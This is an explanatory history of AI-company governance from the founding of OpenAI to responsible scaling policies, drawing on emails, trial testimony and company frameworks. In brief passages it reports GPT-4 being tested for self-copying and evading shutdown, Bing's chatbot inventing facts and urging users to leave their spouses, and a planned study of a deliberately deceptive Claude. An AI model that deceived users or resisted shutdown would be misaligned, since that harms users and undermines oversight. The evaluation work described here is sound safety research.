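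They kept negotiating. A draft ownership table in September gave Musk 51.20% of the shares and gave Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, and that his influence would fall to about 25% on a 16-person board.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They admitted that they had kept quiet about their worries for fear of losing both men as partners. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that control, but they had concluded from the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once a company was really on track to AGI, the company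 would matter more than any individual, so threatening to resign would give them little power.

They then applied the argument against DeepMind to their own company. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", so they thought it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They had doubts about Altman as well, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". They also admitted that the thought of financial returns in two or three years had influenced their own decisions, and said this was why they hadn't pushed harder on control.

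Musk answered nine minutes later that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

OpenAI published this email to defend itself against Musk, and its commentary focuses on his demands. But the passages about Altman don't help the company's case, so the publication is hard to dismiss as pure advocacy. Copies of the email differ slightly in one phrase about a non-solicitation agreement, but not on control. The catastrophe feared in this argument was one person holding power over everyone else.

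### "Certain failure relative to Google"

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, agreed that its funding could not reach the necessary scale. He added that a laboratory that couldn't compete but kept publishing might make things worse, because Google could copy its advances for free. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow".

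Brockman's reply of 31 January is among the clearest private statements about racing in the exhibits. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into "the safety/control problem", and wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He thought OpenAI should make it known that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he called for custom chips, a massive data centre, and growth from about 40 employees at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, though no solution came in that time. His belief makes the two halves of the email consistent, since a laboratory that will soon know how to make AGI safe has good reason to grow quickly.

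Musk told the staff on 20 February that he was leaving and would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. According to trial testimony, he called an employee a "jackass" for raising the question of safety. The witnesses came from a company Musk was suing, so they had a motive to describe him unfavorably, and one angry reply is weak evidence of his views on safety in general. But it suggests how unwelcome the question could be to a leader who believed he was behind.

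Around the same time, Zilis texted Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could meaningfully do so. In December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

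His forecast looks badly wrong today, but it was conditional, and OpenAI later met much of the condition. In March 2019 it created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that capped investors' returns. An earlier version of the terms had warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In October 2020 Altman was still using DeepMind to justify the partnership, writing to Musk that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

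### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. His claims over the course of the case included breach of a charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. Field sums up the dispute as being over whether OpenAI had deviated from its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

Because its finding was about timing, the jury did not decide whether the founders' early emails amounted to an enforceable promise, whether the for-profit company betrayed the mission, or whether OpenAI had been careful enough about catastrophic risk. Both Musk and OpenAI can therefore go on citing the same exhibits. The emails remain good evidence of what the founders told one another, but they are weaker evidence of what each founder privately wanted, since everyone in these exchanges was trying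 to win money or control from the others.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, about ten weeks after Brockman's email. It said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

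The promise directly addresses the danger in Armstrong's model because it amounts to a pledge of low enmity towards a careful rival. If the rival believed the promise, it could slow down near the end of the race and perhaps also gain the loser's researchers and computers.

In practice the clause is hard to invoke. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and experts can disagree for years about whether a system is close to that. There is no accepted way to calculate a company's chance of success in the next two years. The clause gives the probability only as a typical example, so even a clear forecast of 51% would not automatically bind OpenAI. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and its founders had spent three years describing the leading candidate, DeepMind, as a potential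 dictatorship.

The clause also depends on one project being visibly ahead. If several companies have similar models, each can say that it is as close as the others and that there is nobody to assist. The promise has also become harder to keep since 2018, when OpenAI was a small non-profit with no product. To keep it now, OpenAI would have to tell investors and thousands of employees that it was giving up its main business. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, but that alone doesn't prove bad faith, because it has never publicly acknowledged that the conditions were met.

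### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI also said in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. Accordingly, in February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model trained to predict the next word on some eight million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI released one less than a tenth of the size. It feared people would use the larger model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. This appears to be the first time a leading AI laboratory publicly justified a release decision by the risk of misuse.

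These harms were far less severe than mass death. OpenAI presented the decision as an experiment and a rehearsal for more dangerous models. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the smaller versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In surveys, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version. A detector could identify the full model's output about 95% of the time, which Solaiman and colleagues considered too unreliable to use alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

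Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity and of keeping independent researchers from checking its work. The lack of misuse doesn't settle that dispute, since the delay may have helped prevent misuse or the model may never have been very useful to criminals. Withholding the model could hold others back by only a few months, because OpenAI had already described its method. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing time.

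GPT-2 was also an easy case, because OpenAI wasn't selling it and lost no revenue by waiting. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to restrict access to its successor, GPT-3. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 through a paid online service and kept the model itself on its own computers. It could then cut off abusive customers, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model, and charge the rest. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

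### The departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues left with him or soon after, including his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. They announced Anthropic in May 2021 with $124 million in funding.

OpenAI's friendly statement at the time said that the group was planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". Many outsiders concluded that the founders had left in protest at the Microsoft deal and the commercial turn that followed.

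Dario Amodei has rejected that explanation. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he pointed out that he had helped build and sell GPT-3. He said his disagreement was over how to commercialise AI and how to run a company that might build something so powerful. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. Daniela Amodei has similarly described a small group who wanted to make a focused bet on research and safety together.

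Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, adds more personal reasons, including quarrels over who would run the language-model work and distrust of Altman. Sutskever and Brockman had likewise complained in 2017 that they couldn't fully trust Altman's judgement.

These accounts can all be partly true. Someone who distrusts a company's leader will also doubt that leader's promises about safety, and commercial pressure makes such promises matter more. But most of the explanations come from people who were by then running or defending competing companies, and no emails from the time of the split, comparable to the 2017 exchange, have settled which reason came first. Amodei's group believed that models would keep getting more capable as they got bigger, and they set out to build their own. Their reason for leaving was not that they thought large models too dangerous to build.

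## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the removal of Sam Altman, 2022–2023

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 50 employees, finished training its first chatbot, Claude. Dario Amodei had never seen such a powerful model, and he decided not to release it. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a 2024 TIME profile, he worried about the consequences of releasing it and wanted more internal safety testing. He also wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. That race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

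Perrigo thinks the decision to hold Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that behave responsibly. He sounded more certain in a later podcast interview. NDTV reported him saying that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" without enough time to build the systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to release its model. "Probably the world gained a few months", he said, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, though he acknowledged a clear cost to the business.

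This was a unilateral pause, one a company makes whether or not its rivals do the same. But every account of the motives comes from Anthropic's leaders, speaking after the decision had already helped the company's reputation for caution. Anthropic hasn't published its discussions from 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether staff also doubted that 50 people could run a product for millions of users.

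The benefit is harder to establish than the cost, because it depends on what OpenAI would have done otherwise. The Atlantic reported in November 2023, citing people who had worked at OpenAI, that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic spread through OpenAI in 2022 and that its leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. If that is right, Anthropic's unreleased model still put pressure on OpenAI, whose leaders could hear that Anthropic was close but had no reliable way of knowing that it had chosen to wait.

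### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, but it built ChatGPT on an older one.

The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI had no warning. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who had joined the board in 2021, testified in 2026 that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She had come to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

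Altman could reasonably have thought of ChatGPT as a minor product, since OpenAI already sold access to similar models and few people there expected it to become a sensation. But the board learned of the launch from Twitter, so it had no chance to ask beforehand whether the launch might start a race.

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams onto AI products. Pichai later said that he hadn't issued a code red himself, though others at Google might have used the phrase. Internal slides that the newspaper described in January 2023 are better evidence of what changed. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, speed up ethics reviews through a "green lane" and "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.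 The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. They show Google loosening its release process because of a rival, but they don't show anyone weighing that change against the risk of mass death.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the head of AI governance had also overruled her team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. She disputed this and said that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain that month and put Hassabis, who had spent years seeking independence from Google, in charge of the combined group, which was supposed to catch up with OpenAI.

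### GPT-4 as a release decision

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 but did not announce it until 14 March 2023. In the system card, OpenAI said it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revision, partly because of the danger of an AI race. It had also recruited forecasters to predict how the release would affect the speed of AI development elsewhere. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3, but OpenAI did not delay the release by the extra six months.

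Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to outside experts in chemical, biological and nuclear risks to test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who examined how someone might use the model to attack military computer systems, told the Financial Times (2023) that she hadn't expected "quite such a detailed how-to". She and other security testers found the model's answers considerably safer by the end of testing.

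The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, abilities that could help it escape human control. It found the model ineffective at these tasks. However, the centre had only early versions, which it could not train further for the tasks, and OpenAI released a later version with improvements the centre had not tested. Its findings were therefore less reassuring about the released model.

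Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and used OpenAI's models in its own products, took part in the decision to release GPT-4 through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a submission to the British government that October and said it had reviewed GPT-4. The two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and defined levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then carried out a separate review of each product.

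These thresholds set when the board had to look at a model, but not what result would stop a release. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash".

The public had been using GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft confirmed in March that its new Bing chatbot had run on the model for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Bing had made up facts and urged users to leave their spouses. OpenAI had warned Microsoft, which was paying for its computers, to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*. Microsoft said it had tested the system extensively with OpenAI beforehand, begun with a limited preview and capped the length of conversations.

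### The test in India

Months before Bing's launch, Microsoft had tried a version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in 2026 about the test, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low.

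In February 2023, Microsoft said that its tests in India, which had begun in 2020, used "earlier models", according to Semafor. A spokesman later told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, but the company eventually confirmed that it was, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. With both Microsoft's confirmation and Campbell's sworn testimony, the basic event is well established. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes a user's public complaint in November 2022 about the chatbot's behaviour in India.

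It is less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew. According to Madhyamam, an investigation by The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, another director, reportedly heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. But according to the same account, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. If Altman didn't yet know about the test, he was not concealing it at the meeting. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central. These reports support the claim that Microsoft bypassed the safety board, but they do not establish that Altman hid this.

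### Warnings and launches in the same months

In March 2023 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It described an "out-of-control race", as Contrary Research notes. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated xAI, his new AI company. On 30 May Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

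| 2023 | Public warnings | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| February | Altman writes that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world | Microsoft previews Bing's chatbot, running on GPT-4 |
| March | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | OpenAI releases GPT-4, Anthropic releases Claude and Google opens Bard |
| May | Altman asks the US Senate for a licensing agency; the three chief executives sign the extinction statement | Google opens Bard to some 180 countries and territories; OpenAI releases a ChatGPT phone app |
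| July | Amodei warns senators of AI capable of "large-scale destruction" as soon as 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 2 |

Altman had written about the same danger in private emails in 2015, when he had no product to advertise. Marketing, the motive some critics saw in the public warnings, doesn't explain those emails. The extinction statement committed its signatories to nothing, so they could sign it and still believe that their own company should stay in the lead. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start "for some time", but outsiders can't tell whether the reason was caution or a shortage of chips.

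Anthropic's fundraising that spring reveals more about its view of the race than its public warnings do. It was seeking up to $5 billion over two years for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", according to a leaked investor presentation described by Vox. TechCrunch, which also obtained the presentation, reported a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had withheld Claude to avoid a race. It had a reason to exaggerate to investors, but anyone who believed the prediction would think they had much more to lose from any future delay.

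Anthropic also still wanted frontier models for its safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox that this research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to experiment on such models. One team was planning to train a version of Claude to deceive its users, to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception.

### The case against Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. The best evidence of their reasons came later, in depositions and testimony for *Musk v. Altman*.

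Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about after a series of departures. At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He recommended firing Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

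Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted he hadn't checked several of her claims with the people involved, because "it didn't occur to me". For example, he accused Altman in the memo of lying to Murati about whether OpenAI's legal team thought GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through that board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

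Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* reports that Murati said in her own deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from the board's review. Because she heard the claim from Altman himself, her testimony supports the most important safety allegation in the memo much better than Sutskever's does. But she also described her criticism of Altman as "management related".

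Toner and McCauley gave similar reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the directors could not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. TechCrunch's examples included a dispute over Toner's board seat. After Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach and implicitly criticised OpenAI's, Altman allegedly told another director, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

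Sutskever was not a neutral witness on that dispute. He testified that he considered Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. He still held a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees in the lawsuit, so he had no obvious financial reason to criticize its chief executive.

### A dispute about candour, safety or power

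The sworn accounts and the outside review best support the explanation that the board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust had broken down between the old board and Altman, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever likewise said in his deposition that the process was "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

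OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who commissioned it held their seats because of the deal that brought Altman back. But Toner, who was on the other side of the dispute, gave the same motive. She told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about trust and not AI safety (reported in Fortune, 2023).

There is no good evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular dangerous model, though some early reports suggested this. Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery, called Q*, that they feared could threaten humanity, but a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Neither Toner nor McCauley gave Q* as a reason for the dismissal in the testimony reported from the trial.

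Still, safety was part of the dispute over candour. The directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of profit, and they depended on Altman for information about dangers they couldn't see themselves. If he was willing to mislead a senior colleague about a safety review, they had reason to doubt what he would tell them about a far more dangerous model, even if GPT-4 Turbo was harmless.

Sutskever waited to move against Altman until he had the votes to remove him. His complaints included conflicting promises that Altman had made to him and a fellow researcher about how the company would be run. He also had a bleak view of who would end up controlling AGI. In his deposition he said that the person in charge would most likely be "very good with the way of power" and that the choice would be "like choosing between different politicians". Sutskever had helped write the 2017 email warning Musk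 about an AGI dictatorship, and had chosen Altman over Musk at the time.

### How the board lost

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and they kept him out at first. Axios reports in *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* that texts shown at the trial include his repeated pleas to join board meetings, which were refused. But the board had not secured the support of the staff or Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

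By Saturday 18 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman's team, California Insider reported. He testified that he didn't want recruiters to poach OpenAI's employees. He also said the board never gave him a clear explanation, and called the affair "amateur city". During the crisis he had said publicly of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He told the court he had meant to reassure customers, according to The American Bazaar. The description was also fair, since Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money.

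On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares. Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, later supported his return. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company, according to Fortune.

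Over the weekend, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but that the other directors were much more open to it and Toner seemed the most supportive. The Amodeis were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. The merger would have resembled this, though nothing in Sutskever's account suggests that anyone invoked the clause.

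The directors and the executives also disagreed about what the mission required. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with it. Sutskever told the lawyers that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this wasn't such a case. Her position follows from the idea of a non-profit that exists to protect humanity, but it had very little appeal for employees who had heard no specific reason to give up their jobs and shares.

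Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Nadella had no vote on the new directors. But according to GeekWire, he objected to two candidates in messages with Altman and other executives: Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a video-game executive and investor.

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that threatening to resign would give them little power once a company was on course for AGI. In 2023 hundreds of employees threatened to resign together, with Microsoft ready to hire them, and they overturned the board's decision in five days. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make his employees work for his replacement. If the whole team had moved to Microsoft, the same research would probably have continued without the non-profit's oversight.

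The episode is weaker evidence about how a board would fare if it tried to block a dangerous model. The directors who removed Altman gave no public examples of what he had done, and they did not ask staff to choose between profit and a known danger. A board that published frightening test results might win much more support. But it would still need employees and investors to accept the financial loss, and it might have to make its case while rivals were releasing similar models. McCauley testified that it was "very suboptimal" for one chief executive to make decisions with the public good at stake, and that the failure of OpenAI's governance was a reason for stronger government regulation.

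## Turning feared scenarios into written thresholds, 2023–2024

ARC Evals, which later became METR, was the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4. In September 2023 it proposed that AI companies write down in advance which test results should make them stop. In such a "responsible scaling policy", according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states how dangerous a model it can handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or improving its models.

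METR wanted the idea to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If tests found dangerous abilities, development would stop until the protections were strong enough. Otherwise it would continue. Both groups could accept that without agreeing on how dangerous AI was, provided they trusted the tests.

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) explained why the tests had to be frequent. He said that general progress in AI was predictable, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire a particular skill, such as constructing biological weapons. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously gain a rocket boost.

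### From a feared attack to a rule

Suppose a company's staff are worried about a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test, so they begin by describing a specific attack, in which someone who has taken one undergraduate biology course tries to start an outbreak with a pathogen that experts already know how to make. Developers call this threat modelling. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out to identify who might attack, their goal, method and target, and how likely and how damaging the attack would be. Developers adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

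Next, the staff ask what prevents this person from succeeding today, and whether a model could remove the obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the obstacle as a lack of knowledge, since non-experts don't know which agents could do great harm or how to acquire and misuse them. METR feared that a model could walk a would-be terrorist through biology protocols in detail. The ability that matters is therefore accurate guidance through a long practical procedure, since reciting facts that a search engine would also find adds little.

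The staff then decide how much help is too much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four levels for this kind of threat. At Low, a model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine. At Medium, it helps existing experts make a known weapon. At High, it enables anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to make one. At Critical, it enables anyone at all to do so. Enabling the novice in this example would meet the High threshold. Google DeepMind's equivalent is a model that can "significantly" enable a non-expert, and Anthropic's is one that would "substantially" increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. None of the three companies defined these terms numerically.

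IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policy with British government guidance, recommends numerical thresholds, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes these "risk thresholds" from "capability thresholds", which specify what a model can do. A company can test whether students do better with a model's help, but it can't observe a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic. A threshold written in words is easier to test against, though it leaves more room for argument about whether a model has crossed it.

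The company also needs a test that gives warning before a model becomes dangerous. One of OpenAI's illustrations is a trial in which undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions for developing a dangerous agent. Some use only a search engine and others also use GPT. Testers then compare the instructions for accuracy, completeness and innovation. If the students with GPT do no better, the model stays at Low. OpenAI printed placeholders where the results would go. Real results would only measure how well people write instructions, and a novice with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

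Testers have to get past the model's trained refusals, because someone who stole the model could remove them cheaply. Anthropic therefore counted a model as having a dangerous ability if extra work could bring it out for less than 1% of the model's original training cost.

Another problem is that a model can pass a threshold in the middle of training. Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better methods. It aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. For example, if the alarm goes off at 100 units, the danger should begin at about 600. A model tested at 99 units wouldn't set off the alarm, but it would be tested again by 396, well before the danger.

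Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in computation, with a buffer of the same size. The same model could reach 594 units before its next test, which leaves almost no margin unless the real buffer is larger than planned. OpenAI promised to test after every doubling but did not specify a buffer. These calculations all depend on a guess about how much computation separates the alarm from the danger, and Amodei himself argued that particular skills arrive unpredictably.

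With the test in place, the staff choose safeguards. For a model that could help with bioweapons, METR proposed that users, including employees, be unable to get that help, and that security be good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. If users could still get the help, the company should not deploy the model, even internally. If the weights could still be stolen, it should secure them as well as it can and stop developing models with such abilities.

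Anthropic turned these ideas into more specific requirements. World-class experts would have to fail to get dangerous help from the protected model after spending at least many dozens of hours trying on each topic. Groups without a state's resources should be unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and a state should be able to steal them only at significant expense.

Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the results. If the students with the model did far better than the others, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, would report that the model had reached High. The Safety Advisory Group would assess the evidence and suggest next steps, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI could not release the model until its safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium, which it would check by repeating the tests on the protected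 version. Those safeguards could include restricting the model to trusted users.

### The first versions compared

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks or keep to the ones they had. AGORA's policy archive has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since replaced the versions described here.

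| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks; autonomy and self-copying | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biology; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Severe risks, which each company identifies |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3; level 4 not yet defined | Low, Medium, High and Critical for each risk | Seven "Critical Capability Levels" | Each company defines "intolerable" risk |
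| Who decides | Nobody named for releases; an officer oversees compliance | Chief executive or delegate, after advice | Nobody named | Each company assigns roles |
| Power to overrule | Board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust | Board can reverse decisions | None stated | None stated |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above Medium; no further development above High | Put work on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests | "In the extreme", don't develop or release |

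Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The analogy is loose, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore defined only ASL-2, the level its models had reached, and ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. It was concerned with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

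According to Amodei, the policy was a formal directive of Anthropic's board, which was ultimately accountable to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the first version, the trust received test results and quarterly reports on compliance, and the board had to consult it before changing the policy. But the trust had no stated right to block a particular release. It had only indirect power over releases, through its role in choosing directors.

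Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch. He advised other companies to build the policy's deadlines into their product plans, so that late safety work would delay model training or product launches. A product manager who wants to launch in spring then has a reason to want the security team fully staffed, but also a reason to want the tests to find nothing.

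OpenAI was more explicit about who would decide, and it gave its safety experts little formal power. The company's leaders appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group and could make decisions without it, so the group could not "filibuster", as OpenAI put it. The board had more formal power because it could reverse decisions, but OpenAI published the framework only a month after employees and Microsoft had forced the board to take Altman back. The board did not have a Safety and Security Committee until May 2024, according to OpenAI (2025). In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked the framework's separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

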